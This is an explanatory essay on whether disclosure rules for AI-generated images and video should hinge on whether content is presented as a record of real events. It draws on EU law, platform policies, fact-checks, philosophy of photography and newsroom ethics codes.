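# Should disclosure rules for synthetic media depend on the claim the content makes?

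## What disclosure rules ask for, and how a record differs from an illustration

Disclosure rules for synthetic media are laws, professional codes and platform policies that require someone to tell an audience when AI has made or altered what they see or hear. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that AI has generated, or has altered in a way that changes what they show, such as by adding water to a photograph of a dry street. Evening out a photograph's colours does not make it synthetic. The EU, China and California have such rules in law, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four social networks. Most large platforms have also written their own. The rules differ on what should trigger the duty to disclose: the use of AI, the way a publisher presents the result, or the harm that follows if people get it wrong.

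Looking carefully is no substitute for disclosure. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people tried to tell real photographs from AI-made ones and got 54% right, when guessing would have given them about half. Pavão chose difficult cases on purpose, so people may do better on ordinary images. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI content has become harder to tell from the real thing since January 2025, and cites a study in which listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time.

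### Marks, labels and who has to add them

A mark is a machine-readable signal in a file that shows its AI origin. It may be an invisible watermark or signed metadata, such as the provenance record that software attaches under the standard published by C2PA (2025), an industry coalition. A label is a notice that people can see or hear without any tools.

Fake images of a flood on the border between Nepal and China in August 2026 show how invisible watermarks and visible labels work in practice. In *Fake footage of Nepal-Tibet flood circulates online*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact examined a video of a wave destroying houses and sweeping away cars, which people had shared thousands of times as footage of the disaster. The file contained SynthID, a watermark that Google's AI tools embed, which established the video's origin but was invisible to viewers. Nicholas (2026), in *Fake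 flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, checked a before-and-after picture of a wrecked town that had both kinds of signal. Detection software found a SynthID watermark in the image, and Meta, which owns Facebook, had put an "AI content" notice on the post.

A mark helps ordinary viewers only if someone reads it, and often no one does. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and found a detectable signal in 15 of the files. They then posted the files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. A day later, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads.

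Toolmakers are best placed to add a mark. The EU's AI Act calls them providers, meaning those who develop an AI system and put it on the market. Article 50 of the Act has required providers to mark the output of new generative systems since 2 August 2026. For systems already on sale by then, the duty began on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers add the mark when the picture is generated, before anyone has decided what it is for, so the duty is the same for a hoax and a greeting card. In an example from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the provider must mark the AI fakes on a family's Christmas card, but the family need not label them.

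Labels are mostly the publisher's job. The AI Act requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system professionally, to label deep fakes. It defines a deep fake as an image, sound recording or video that AI made or altered, that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission adds that the deployer cannot rely on the provider's mark, because people must be able to perceive the disclosure unaided. Private individuals have no such duty, even when they spread a deep fake on social media, unless they regularly make money from the activity. Where several businesses are involved, the duty depends on who controls the AI. An insurer that commissions an advertisement and leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI is not a deployer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on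 Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary text of June 2026, has one section for providers on marks and another for deployers on labels, with an optional EU icon.

A social network that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to label anything. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, lists prominent markings on deceptive synthetic content among the steps that the largest platforms can take against systemic risks. Rijsbosch and colleagues read this as a clear expectation but not a direct legal duty.

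Platforms also set disclosure rules for uploaders, and these differ considerably. As of August 2026, TikTok required users to disclose AI-made or significantly edited content with realistic-looking scenes or people, and YouTube had a similar rule for photorealistic content. Instagram required disclosure for realistic video and audio but not for still images. X offered a labelling option but did not require its use. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes labelling as a practice that spreads responsibility across providers, deployers, platforms, uploaders and even viewers. The Digital Services Act expects platforms to give viewers a way to flag suspect content.

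### One flooded street, four uses

Suppose someone uses an image generator to make a photorealistic picture of a flooded street, with water up to the door handles of the parked cars. The street does not exist, but it would pass for one in many towns. Four people then publish the same file.

The first is a news editor, who runs it above a report with today's date and names a town in the caption. The editor is making a record claim, a stated or implied representation that a picture or recording shows a real event, person or thing as it was. The editor doesn't need to write the word "photograph", because readers are used to seeing photographs above news reports, and the date and place name suggest that the picture shows a real event.

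An essayist uses the picture to open a piece on sea levels at the end of the century. This use is illustrative because the picture explains, decorates or evokes, and the essayist makes no record claim with it. Readers know that nobody can have photographed the year 2100. Mila's *Imagine the Climate Future in your Neighbourhood* describes a similar real example, the Quebec AI institute's website *This Climate Does Not Exist*. Visitors enter an address, and an algorithm adds flooding, wildfire or smog to the Google Street View image of it. The street is real, but visitors can tell from the site's name that the flood is imaginary.

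An insurance company puts the picture in an advertisement for flood cover, over the line "Would you be ready?" This use is also illustrative, because the picture stands for the sort of thing that happens to people. If the line were "Our customers' street, last March", the company would be making a record claim with the same picture.

The last is a satirist, who posts the picture with the announcement that the mayor has opened a new public swimming pool. The joke is about the drains, and it works only if people see that there is no pool, so the satirist isn't seriously claiming that there is one. It is less clear whether the post makes a record claim about the flood. Someone who gets the joke may still take the picture for a snapshot of a local street after last week's rain. The use is illustrative if the audience understands that the whole post, including the picture, is invented.

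The file is identical in all four cases, so whether there is a record claim depends on how the publisher uses it: the caption, the date, the kind of page, and what the audience has learned to expect there.

### Authentic is one thing, true is another

When people ask whether a picture of a flood is real, they may be asking whether it is authentic, meaning that it was made in the way it appears to have been made, or whether what it conveys in its setting is true, for instance that this town flooded today. A picture that looks like a camera's record of a street is authentic if a camera recorded that street. The European Commission makes this distinction in its reading of the deep fake definition, where authenticity concerns the content's source or creation process and truthfulness concerns its factual correctness. The two overlap somewhat, because the Commission also counts the accurate course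 of an event as part of authenticity. The narrower sense of authenticity, which covers only how the content was made, is easier to apply.

If the town in the news editor's example really did flood this morning, the caption is right about the place and the date, and the water may well have reached the door handles, but the picture is still a fabrication. Readers would be right about the flood but would wrongly believe that somebody stood there and photographed it. Something like this happened after Typhoon Tino left Cebu, in the Philippines, deeply flooded in November 2025. VERA Files, a Philippine fact-checking group, found that a widely shared image of Cebu under water was probably AI-made. The user who posted it on X did not label it, and the caption was an argument about property developers stripping the mountains bare.

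Now suppose the editor replaces the AI picture with a genuine photograph of a different town that flooded some years ago. The photograph is authentic, but the report's message about it is false. Footage from the same typhoon was misused in this way. VERA Files' *Old video PASSED OFF as recent flooding in Batangas* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a Facebook page calling itself "news tv" posted a ten-second clip of a submerged street and presented it as Lipa, Batangas, after that month's monsoon rains. The clip was genuine, but it was filmed in another province, Negros Oriental, on 4 November 2025.

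Professional newsrooms also reuse old pictures for new events. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site, found that several news outlets had illustrated new reports of floods in Indonesia with the same old flood photograph. One outlet credited the picture to Reuters but gave no date, location or caption. Nicholas found footage of a 2025 mudslide in India among the false pictures of the Nepal flood, alongside the AI-made images.

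A picture can also be AI-made and make a false claim. During Hurricane Helene in 2024, a Facebook user posted a picture of a street full of submerged cars with the words "Gatlinburg, Tennessee today". In *Fabricated photo appears to show Gatlinburg, Tennessee, flooded*, O'Rourke (2024) reports that the picture was AI-made and that Gatlinburg had not flooded, although much of the surrounding region had.

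The two questions can also have different answers in the illustrative uses, though the message there is of a different kind. The essayist's message is that streets like this one may be under water by 2100, and its truth depends on projections of sea level. The insurer's message is that floods are a danger and that its policy will help. If the policy excluded flood damage, that message would be just as false over a genuine photograph. The satirist's message is an opinion about the mayor.

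### Three kinds of rule

A claim-based rule requires disclosure only when synthetic content makes a record claim. An origin-based rule requires disclosure if AI made or altered the content, whatever anyone uses it to say. An effect-based rule requires disclosure, or imposes liability, when content is likely to mislead people in a way that matters, however it was made.

| The AI-made flooded street in | Claim-based rule | Origin-based rule | Effect-based rule |
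|---|---|---|---|
| a dated news report | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose if readers are likely to form a false belief that matters |
| an essay on future sea levels | No duty | Disclose | Usually no duty |
| an insurance advertisement | No duty, unless the wording presents the flood as a real one | Disclose | Disclose if the picture is likely to mislead buyers about the risk or the cover |
| a satirical post | No duty, if the picture is plainly part of the joke | Disclose | Disclose if a real part of the audience is likely to believe in the flood, with consequences |

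The origin-based column is the simplest because it depends only on how the content was made. In practice, few origin-based rules are as broad as the definition. TikTok's and YouTube's rules for uploaders cover content made with AI or heavy editing only if it looks realistic, so they would apply to the flooded street in all four uses but not to a cartoon of it.

The news report shows why the effect-based column has so many conditions. If the town stayed dry, readers may cancel a journey or fear for relatives, and the case for a duty to disclose is obvious. If the town flooded as the report describes, readers are wrong only about where the picture came from, and anyone applying an effect-based rule has to decide whether that mistake matters by itself. A claim-based rule avoids this question because the editor presented the picture as a record when it wasn't one.

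The trigger for a disclosure duty is separate from the content of the label. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, separate labels about the way something was made, which they call process-based, from warnings that it may mislead people, which they call harm-based. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI credits in social media feeds, adds that a label can combine the two. An origin-based rule suits a process-based label, and an effect-based rule suits a harm-based one. Under a claim-based rule, whether a label is required depends on how the publisher presents the picture, but the label itself would most likely be process-based, stating that AI made the picture.

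The clip from Negros Oriental was genuine footage with a false caption about what it recorded. Because it was not synthetic, neither a claim-based nor an origin-based rule would have required the Facebook page to disclose anything. An effect-based rule could cover it, since such a rule applies however the content was made.

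## The case for letting the claim decide

To apply a claim-based rule, an editor or regulator needs a test that works on a particular publication. One workable version has three conditions, and the publisher has to disclose only if all three hold:

1. **Origin.** The content is synthetic.
2. **Presentation.** The publisher presents the content, in words or through its setting, as showing what happened.
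3. **Reliance.** The audience that the publisher can foresee would rely on the content as a record.

The origin condition leaves out trivial uses of AI, but it is hard to decide which uses are trivial. Sekwenz argues that the question is whether the use of AI "materially changes the communicative status of content", and gives beauty filters, AI-written captions, extended backgrounds and swapped faces as borderline cases. Sekwenz doesn't define the phrase, but a natural reading is that communicative status means what an audience may take a picture to be, such as a record or a joke. On that reading, the same edit can matter in one context and not in another. If a magazine designer extends the sky above a mountain to make room for a title, the edit changes nothing readers were relying on. If a campaign team uses the same tool to extend the crowd at a rally, the picture no longer records how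 many people came. So the edit alone doesn't always settle whether the origin condition is met, which may also depend on what the publisher presents the picture as showing.

"What happened" has to include what somebody said. *How to do things with deepfakes* (Roberts, 2023) separates fakes that serve as a fabricated record of events from fakes that work like recorded messages, which people use to give instructions or accept proposals. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* (Flattery and Miller, 2024) opens with the example of a fake from early 2022 that showed President Zelensky urging Ukrainians to surrender. A soldier who believed it would have taken it more as an order than as news. The presentation condition still covers the video, because the order has force only if Zelensky really gave it.

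People rely on a picture as a record when they take it as a reason to believe that things were as it shows. The mistake doesn't have to cause harm, so the news editor who illustrates a true flood report with the AI picture meets all three conditions.

A publisher can state or imply that a picture shows what happened, so the rule has a strict and a broad version. Under the strict version, publishers must disclose only if they state it, for example in a caption with a place and a date or in a voice-over such as "this was the high street this morning". The Facebook user who wrote "Gatlinburg, Tennessee today" over an AI-made street would have had to disclose. The X user who posted a picture of Cebu under water with an argument about property developers would not, because the caption contained no statement about the picture. Under the broad version, the context of a post can be enough to require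 disclosure. A photorealistic picture of a flooded city, posted while that city's flood is in the news, implies that someone photographed it, so the X user would have had to disclose too.

Two people who read the same post will usually agree on what the strict version of the rule requires. But publishers can easily evade it by deleting the caption and letting readers draw the conclusion themselves. The broad version better serves the rule's purpose, because people rely on the picture in the same way whether a caption or a page layout prompted them.

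The closest published proposal to a claim-based rule is the "dual-policy" answer to the question of which deepfakes deserve protection as free expression. Barber (2023) describes and rejects it in *Freedom of expression meets deepfakes*. Under this policy, overt deepfakes, whose makers signal the fakery or expect the context to reveal it, would have the same protection as any other expression. People who use covert deepfakes, whose makers hide the fakery, would have to "make the fakery explicit or expect to be targeted". This would apply even in a good cause, such as a malaria campaign whose producers made David Beckham appear to speak several languages. Barber's objections also apply to a claim-based rule.

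### The argument from borrowed evidence

The argument for the rule has four premises:

1. A photograph gives its audience evidence that goes beyond the word of the person who shows it.
2. A synthetic picture gives no such evidence.
3. Someone who presents a synthetic picture as a record leads the audience to treat it as evidence of that kind.
4. Someone who uses the same picture as an illustration does not.

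If all four are true, disclosure should be required when content makes the record claim, because people would otherwise rely on evidence that doesn't exist.

**Photographs as evidence.** The philosopher Gregory Currie calls photographs traces because, like footprints and death masks, they are impressions caused by the object itself. Brick, in *Identifying Documentary; Against the Trace Account*, illustrates this with Currie's example of a photographer who wrongly believes there is a pink elephant in the room. An elephant may well appear if she paints the scene, but not if she photographs it, because the photograph depends on what is in front of the lens, whatever she believes. Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, points out that a photograph of a politician lunching with a known criminal may convince us that the politician is corrupt, when a drawing of it would not.

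Hyska, in *The politics of past and future*, describes the difference as one between showing and telling, a distinction that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice. In both cases a speaker wants the audience to believe something and to notice that intention. A speaker who tells counts on this noticing to help convince the audience, and so depends on their trust, while a speaker who shows relies on independent evidence. Drawing a brother's red hair is telling, since the drawing is only as reliable as the person who drew it, while leading a friend to the window to see the sunset is showing. Photography let people show things that were far away or long past. When Leland Stanford presented Eadweard Muybridge's photographs of a galloping horse to the painter Meissonier, Meissonier first suspected that someone had removed a picture from the sequence. Then he accepted, without having to take Stanford's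 word for it, that he had been painting the gallop wrongly for thirty years.

Some writers doubt that photographs have this independence. In *AI images are not fake photographs*, Liv Hausken, a media professor at the University of Oslo, tells Torgersen that photography "has always been contested", and thinks it meaningless to contrast true photographs with fake AI images. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, argues that people judge a photograph through their relationship with its source. Few people took Donald Trump seriously when he claimed that a picture of Kamala Harris's supporters was AI-made, because he had a history of lying about photographs and many witnesses had seen the crowd. Hyska accepts that photographs used to let people show things rather than just tell others about them, but thinks that this power is shrinking. Now that anyone can generate a realistic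 picture, even an honest person with a genuine photograph can only tell, because the audience has to trust that the photograph is genuine.

These doubts weaken the premise without removing it. A reader may have to trust a newspaper not to have faked a photograph of a flood. But a reader who does trust it on that point gets details that nobody at the newspaper needs to have noticed, such as how high the water stood against a particular door. A written report contains only what the reporter knew and chose to include. A synthetic picture of the flood has just as many details as the photograph, but they are not evidence of what happened.

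The premise depends on people still giving photographs this credit. In *How to Be Dishonest with Deepfakes* (Blog of the APA, 2025), Tobias Flattery, Miller's co-author, imagines a future in which nobody assumes any digital recording is authentic. Deepfakes might then rarely be dishonest, and a claim-based rule would have little left to protect. The wide sharing of the fake Nepal flood video suggests this future has not arrived.

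Pierini (2023), in *Deepfakes and depiction*, distinguishes two standards for interpreting a picture correctly. A photograph depicts the scene the camera recorded, whatever the photographer meant by it, while a deepfake, like a drawing, depicts what its maker intended. Because deepfakes look like photographs, viewers can no longer be sure which standard to apply. On this account, the purpose of a disclosure is to tell them.

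*Generative AI and photographic transparency* (2025) contains a complication. If a user types a person's name into an image generator, the result may resemble that person whatever the user believes, and in this respect it is like a photograph. But the resemblance doesn't make the image evidence, because a generator would produce the same flooded street whether or not any street had flooded, whereas a camera in a dry street would have recorded a dry street. A photograph partly altered with AI falls in between, since the parts that came from the camera are still traces of the scene.

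In August 1997 the British newspaper *The Mirror* put on its front page a photograph of Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed apparently about to kiss. In the unedited version Fayed was facing another way. Prominent philosophical definitions of lying require the liar to say something, so by those definitions the newspaper would have misled its readers but not lied. The philosopher Emanuel Viebahn argues otherwise in *How pictures can lie* (Oxford University Press, 2019). On his account, liars commit themselves to something they believe to be false, while people who merely mislead leave themselves a way out. If Anne asks Bert whether he is going to a party and he replies that he has to work late, he can later point out that he never said he wasn't going. *The Mirror* had no such way out, because by printing the picture it had claimed that the couple were facing each other. Ordinary usage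 seems to fit this view. In *An empirical perspective on pictorial lies* (2023), Viebahn and Wiegmann asked 623 people to judge cases of insincere communication and concluded that the everyday sense of "lie" extends to pictures.

*The Mirror*'s claim about the couple was false, but when an AI picture accompanies a true flood report, the only falsehood is the implied one that a camera was there. Flattery counts this as a distortion in its own right. In an invented example, a man called Doug makes a deepfake of a politician, Ethel, laughing at racist jokes. Doug misrepresents what Ethel did, and he also misrepresents her as having been filmed doing it. In *Truth and directness in pictorial assertion*, Lewerentz and Viebahn (2023) discuss the related "fishiness" of true assertions that people make with outdated pictures.

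They also explain how someone can make a false assertion with an accurate, unedited picture. The Facebook page with the old clip from Negros Oriental did this, and its record claim was as false as any made with an AI fake. The argument from borrowed evidence therefore gives no reason to limit a rule to synthetic media. The reason for the origin condition is practical, since the publisher of an AI picture can correct the false impression by disclosing that AI made it, while the publisher of a misdated photograph needs to correct the date.

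Every shot of Humphrey Bogart in *Casablanca* records Bogart, but the film is about a character called Rick Blaine. Brick uses this example to distinguish what an image is of from what it is about. Viewers who understand the difference don't treat the film as evidence of how Bogart spent the war. Flattery and Miller reach a similar conclusion from the ethics of honesty, arguing that distorting the facts is dishonest only in a "factual context", where the speaker believes that facts are relevant and that many people expect them. Historical novelists and makers of superhero films are outside such a context, at least for the parts that everyone knows they invented.

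An illustration can still be about something real and serious. Hyska describes an early 2023 broadcast in which the American commentator Jack Posobiec played a deepfake of President Biden invoking the law on military conscription. Posobiec then appeared on screen, said that the speech was AI, and called it a "pre-creation" of what could happen. Hyska treats this as a vivid way of telling people about a feared future, which no one could photograph. But while the speech was playing, viewers could judge only from the setting whether it was real.

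Documentaries are a harder case because the film as a whole is factual even where particular images are not records. Currie holds that people expect most images in a documentary to be traces of its subject. The philosopher Noël Carroll defines documentaries as "films of presumptive assertion", in which the maker asserts the content and intends the audience to recognise this, wherever the images come from. Brick sides with Carroll and points to *The Thin Blue Line*, which relies heavily on re-enactments of a killing, and to *Tower*, which recounts the 1966 sniper attacks in Austin, Texas, mostly through animation. Terrone (2020) observes that a re-enacted scene is a trace of the re-enactment, not of the event. Brick also imagines a film that uses footage of Hitler speaking in Munich in 1935 to represent a speech in Berlin in 1934, and argues that viewers would feel deceived only if the film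 had asserted that the footage showed the earlier speech.

What the broad version of the rule requires depends heavily on who is right. If Currie is right about what people expect, a director who puts a photorealistic AI scene into a documentary thereby implies that it is a record, and has to disclose that it is generated. If Carroll and Brick are right, the director asserts that the events took place but implies nothing about the pictures, unless something further suggests archive footage. Brick's examples only partly support this second view. Nobody would mistake the animation in *Tower* for film from 1966, but viewers could mistake a generated scene with the grain and colours of a 1966 newsreel for archive footage, so the reliance condition would probably require the director to disclose it.

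### Whose understanding fixes the claim

The publisher's intention would be a poor test for whether there is a record claim when a duty depends on the answer. Carroll does define documentary by the maker's intention, and Flattery and Miller define dishonesty by the speaker's. But only the publisher knows the intention for certain, and a publisher accused of fakery can always reply that the picture was just an illustration. Viebahn's account of commitment explains why this reply shouldn't succeed. People commit themselves through what they do in public, so the editors of *The Mirror* could not have undone their claim by reporting what they privately had in mind.

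A rule based on what each viewer actually believed would be no better, because the satirist who announced the mayor's new swimming pool would owe a disclosure if even one viewer missed the joke.

The better standard is what a reasonable member of the foreseeable audience would take the publisher to be presenting. This standard keeps a link with intention, because publishers choose their settings knowing how audiences read them. Carroll similarly notes that distributors and advertisers announce films as fact or fiction, so people almost always know which they are about to see. Flattery's definition of dishonesty has also shifted toward the audience. In the 2024 paper, dishonesty depends on whether the speaker understands the context to be factual, while the definition in the Blog of the APA refers to the audience that the speaker "reasonably foresees". Flattery concludes from the blog definition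 that people who use realistic AI presenters in marketing or education without disclosure often fall short of honesty, because they can easily foresee that many viewers will think they are watching a real person.

Whether content makes a claim depends on how people would reasonably read it, and blame is a separate question. In Flattery's story, an ordinary user called Hank believes Doug's deepfake and shares it. Hank's followers reasonably take him to be presenting a record, so he makes a false record claim. But he isn't dishonest, and he couldn't have disclosed something he didn't know. A sensible rule would penalise only people who knew the content's origin or ought to have known it.

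Barber argues that someone who posts a covert fake can turn the post into an expression of opinion, with a new claim to protection, by adding a comment such as "I believe this is a genuine photograph" or "This may or may not be genuine, what do you think?" Under the reasonable-reading standard, someone who writes the first comment is still making a record claim, with slightly less confidence. Someone who asks what others think because they don't know is not making one. But if the person asking generated the picture an hour earlier, the question is deceptive, and it would be strange to accept it as disclosure.

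Barber's other objection is more serious. To act against covert fakes, an authority has to tell them apart from genuine recordings. Where technology can't do this reliably, officials will judge by whether the scene seems plausible, and if it shows a politician taking a bribe, their judgment may depend on their politics. A claim-based rule doesn't solve this. It can guide publishers who know where their material came from and want to comply, but if a publisher lies about the origin, someone must first prove the true origin. Origin-based rules have the same weakness, but a claim-based rule also requires the authority to establish how the publisher presented the picture, which adds one more thing to dispute.

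### A label takes the claim back

Suppose the news editor complies by printing "AI-generated image" under the picture of the flooded street. Readers who see the label no longer take the picture for a photograph of the town. The editor is no longer presenting it as a record of real events, so the presentation condition no longer holds. Read literally, the rule stops requiring a label once the picture has one.

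The paradox disappears if the editor applies the test to the page as it would look without the label. The editor can then stop presenting the picture as a record, perhaps by moving it to an essay about the future, or can leave it in place and say that AI made it. Since either choice ends the record claim, the rule is in effect a ban on one kind of false claim, written as a duty to disclose. Other fields have long had similar bans. The American *Colgate-Palmolive* case concerned an advertiser that passed off a prop as the real thing in a television demonstration, and newsroom codes forbid editors to present a photo illustration as a news photograph.

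Under a claim-based rule, many publishers will comply by not making the claim, and no label will appear. Whether this is a flaw depends on what disclosure is for. People who want to know how much of what they see comes from AI will learn little from such a rule. People who worry about free expression may object that the rule is still a ban, however mild its wording. But the publisher gives up very little, because the editor can still print the picture and report the flood, just without suggesting that a camera was there. A label defeats the purpose only of publishers who need people to believe the recording is real. *In the Event of Moon Disaster*, an MIT film that Barber discusses, shows a synthetic President Nixon announcing that the 1969 moon landing has failed. Its makers wanted to warn people about deepfakes, so being open about the technique served their purpose.

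A publisher can also withdraw part of a claim, which is useful for altered photographs. Barber mentions a French law that requires the words "photographie retouchée" on advertising images if a model's body has been digitally reshaped. Readers can still believe that the model exists and posed for the picture, while discounting the outline of the body. If a newspaper replaces the sky in a real photograph and prints only "made with AI", readers may doubt the people and buildings as well. Under a claim-based rule, the newspaper would do better to state what it changed, so that it can still claim the rest is a record.

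None of this works unless people notice the label. Flattery expects many viewers, perhaps most, to miss a notice in a film's closing credits or on its title page on a streaming service. Flattery thinks a prominent on-screen notice during the faked passages would work, but that virtually no filmmaker would accept one. Under the reliance condition, a label does not count if the foreseeable audience will overlook it, because people will go on treating the picture as a record. An editor who prints "AI-generated" in small grey type below a caption with today's date is still making the record claim.

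## What photojournalism codes require

Newsrooms separated records from illustrations long before anyone could generate a photorealistic picture. They call a constructed or altered photographic image a photo illustration if they do not offer it as a news photograph, and they hold it to different standards. This is the best precedent for a claim-based rule, but it supports only part of the rule. The newsroom distinction is close to the one between record claims and illustrative uses, but newsroom codes are stricter than a claim-based rule for both categories. They ban synthetic content from news photographs, where a claim-based rule would accept a label. Most of them also require a label on realistic illustrations, which a claim-based rule would exempt from disclosure.

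### Moved pyramids and a darkened face

The February 1982 cover of *National Geographic* became a standard example in arguments about digital alteration. The photographer, Gordon Gahan, had taken a horizontal picture of the pyramids of Giza, and the magazine used a computer to move the pyramids closer together to fit the upright cover. The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the change by comparing it to moving the photographer a few feet to one side.

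Garrett had a point, since readers learned nothing false about Egypt that would matter to them. A rule based on effects might well have allowed the cover. But a photograph is evidence of how things lined up from one particular spot, and no camera had recorded this arrangement. Critics objected to the false record, whether or not it did any harm.

In June 1994 *Time* and *Newsweek* both had cover photos based on the Los Angeles police mug shot of O. J. Simpson, the former American football star charged with two murders. *Newsweek* ran it largely unaltered, while *Time* ran a version in which the artist Matt Mahurin had darkened Simpson's face. The magazines appeared side by side on newsstands, and critics accused *Time* of making a black suspect look more sinister. *Time*'s managing editor, James Gaines, answered that the magazine had intended no racial meaning.

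*Time* had credited the cover inside the magazine as a photo-illustration, which followed the newsroom convention in form. But people who saw only the cover did not see the credit, and a police mug shot makes about as strong a record claim as a picture can. The case is also a problem for any code that treats changes of tone as harmless, because the complaint was only about tone.

### A ban on synthetic content in news photographs

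The American National Press Photographers Association (NPPA) approved a statement on digital manipulation in November 1990 and added it to its bylaws in June 1995, according to iMediaEthics' *NPPA has specific ethics code for digital photography*. The statement, reproduced in RTDNA's *Guidelines for Digital Manipulation*, condemns any alteration of a photograph's content that "deceives the public" and describes photojournalists as responsible for preserving images as a historical record. The NPPA's code of ethics, as reproduced in *Photo Ethics* from the City University of New York's journalism school, forbids manipulating images "in any way that can mislead viewers or misrepresent subjects". This test depends on the manipulation's effect. The code has no separate provision for photo illustrations, so photographers must also consider whether those could mislead.

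The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that supplies pictures to other publishers, has a more absolute rule. In its published standards, *Telling the Story*, it undertakes not to alter the content of a photograph or video, apart from a short list of technical adjustments. AP extended this rule to AI in August 2023. According to Barrett's *Standards around generative AI*, staff may not use generative AI to add or subtract any element of a photo, video or recording, and the agency will refrain from transmitting AI images that it suspects or knows to be "false depictions of reality". AP has since relaxed its approach to text. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) reports that, under guidelines revised in July 2026, its journalists may use AI for translation, headlines and story summaries if a journalist reviews the output. For pictures, News Machines' *How the Associated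 Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* reports that AP made "no generated imagery" a red line from the start.

Under AP's 2023 policy, the editor who put an AI-made picture of a flooded street above a dated news report would have to remove it, even if the caption said "AI-generated image." AP allows an exception when the AI image is itself the subject of the story, but the caption must clearly label it. A report debunking the fake wave in Nepal could therefore show a frame from the video as evidence of what people were sharing, with a label to keep readers from taking it as evidence of the flood.

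The news agency Reuters also forbids its photographers from adding anything to a scene or deleting anything from it. In March 2024, Reuters, AP and the French agency AFP withdrew a photograph of the Princess of Wales with her children, which Kensington Palace had supplied, after noticing signs of editing. The Conversation's *How news organisations decide whether a photo is too edited* explains that the photograph broke the agencies' strict limits on editing, which did not make it fake or AI-generated. The agencies did not offer a labelled version instead, although the picture was harmless and showed a real family.

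The *New York Times* integrity guidelines come closest to a claim test in their wording. They apply their strictest rule to images that "purport to depict reality", which could serve as a short definition of the record claim. The CUNY journalism school's *Veracity of Photos and Graphics* uses nearly the same sentence, in which such images "must be genuine in every way". Under both texts, the rule depends on what the image purports to be, and a label does not excuse an invented part of an image that purports to be a record.

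World Press Photo, an Amsterdam organisation that runs an international contest for press photographers, judges whether images are synthetic only by how they were made. Its *What counts as manipulation* sets out the 2026 rules, which require entrants to make every photograph with a camera. Any synthetic image or use of generative fill, meaning AI that paints in part of a picture, leads to automatic disqualification. Its *Frequently asked questions* repeats the ban for the 2027 contest.

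In November 2023 World Press Photo planned to allow AI images in one category, Open Format, which was separate from the categories for single photographs and photo stories. It reversed the decision after several days of criticism, and *Rules change prohibits generative AI images in all categories* gives "accuracy and trustworthiness" as the reason. The 2027 contest has no Open Format category. An origin test works well here because the contest admits only photojournalism and documentary photography, so every entry makes a record claim and nobody has to decide which ones do.

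These bodies ban synthetic content instead of labeling it partly because a labeled synthetic image isn't useful as a news photograph. Readers look at a picture of a flooded town to see how bad the flood was, and the picture can't show them that once they know AI made it. A newspaper could still use it as decoration, but few editors want decoration on a disaster report. Agencies have a further reason, since other publishers run their pictures and may cut the captions that contain the label.

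The bans are professional rules that readers cannot enforce in court. Employers can dismiss staff and contests can disqualify entrants, but the Society of Professional Journalists, whose code is displayed in many American newsrooms, cannot punish anyone. The society is now revising that code for the first time in 12 years. In *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code*, Noveck (2026) reports that the committee revising it gave AI as its first reason and had produced a 967-word draft by September 2026. The committee also wants the code to guide independent "creator journalists", who often have no editor to stop them from running a synthetic picture.

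### Why editors accept toning and reject cloning

When AP moved from chemical darkrooms to computers in 1990, its executive photo editor, Vincent Alabiso, wrote a policy memo that Nieman Reports has published. He allowed cropping, black-and-white toning, burning (darkening part of a print) and dodging (lightening part of it), which editors had long accepted in the darkroom. Photographers could also retouch scratches and dust spots, but they could never change the content of a photo.

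AP's present standards keep this list and add some detail. Toning must be the minimum needed for clear and accurate reproduction. Photographers may not blur a background, darken it until it disappears, or remove red eye. Under similar rules for sound, an editor may adjust the volume or reduce the hum of a telephone line, but may not add sound effects or use audio from another event. An editor may run a marching band's music unbroken over a sequence of shots if the crew filmed them at the same time and the meaning of the scene stays the same.

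The distinction makes sense if a photograph is a trace of what was in front of the lens. Toning changes how strongly the recorded light shows up, but everything in the frame still got there through the camera. Cloning in an extra object, or painting one out, puts something invented where readers expect a trace. Nieman Reports' *Detecting the Truth in Photos* describes a case from 2004, when AP ended its relationship with a photographer who had digitally raised the water level in a picture. The scene did contain water, but anyone who used the photograph to judge its depth would have been relying on a level the photographer made up.

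Cropping fits this explanation less well, since it also removes things. The usual justification is that every photograph has edges, and a crop gives the view that a narrower frame would have given. That is uncomfortably close to Garrett's defence of moving the pyramids, though a crop does not move anything that remains in the frame. World Press Photo allows cropping only to remove "extraneous details".

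Toning can also remove things from a picture, as when a photographer darkens a crowd until it disappears into a black background. World Press Photo excludes an entry if its checkers find that someone has added or removed an object. If they find heavy changes of colour or contrast, the jury discusses whether these obscure enough of the scene to matter.

World Press Photo allows limited use of AI tools for noise reduction and automatic colour adjustment. It rejects AI enlarging tools such as Adobe Super Resolution because their generative models add new information to the image. An enlarged face in a crowd may look sharper and more convincing than the original, but the software generated the extra detail.

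This approach is much blunter than the origin condition of a claim-based rule, which would excuse a magazine designer who extends a sky to make room for a title. World Press Photo excludes photographs in which someone has copied a strip of material along the border to get a neat crop. It is this strict for practical reasons. Its *Why manipulation matters* explains that manipulation can happen at almost every stage, which makes it hard for a jury to assess. Since 2014 it has therefore asked photographers in the late rounds for their original camera files. Comparing these files with the entries will usually show whether someone added something, but not whether the addition mattered.

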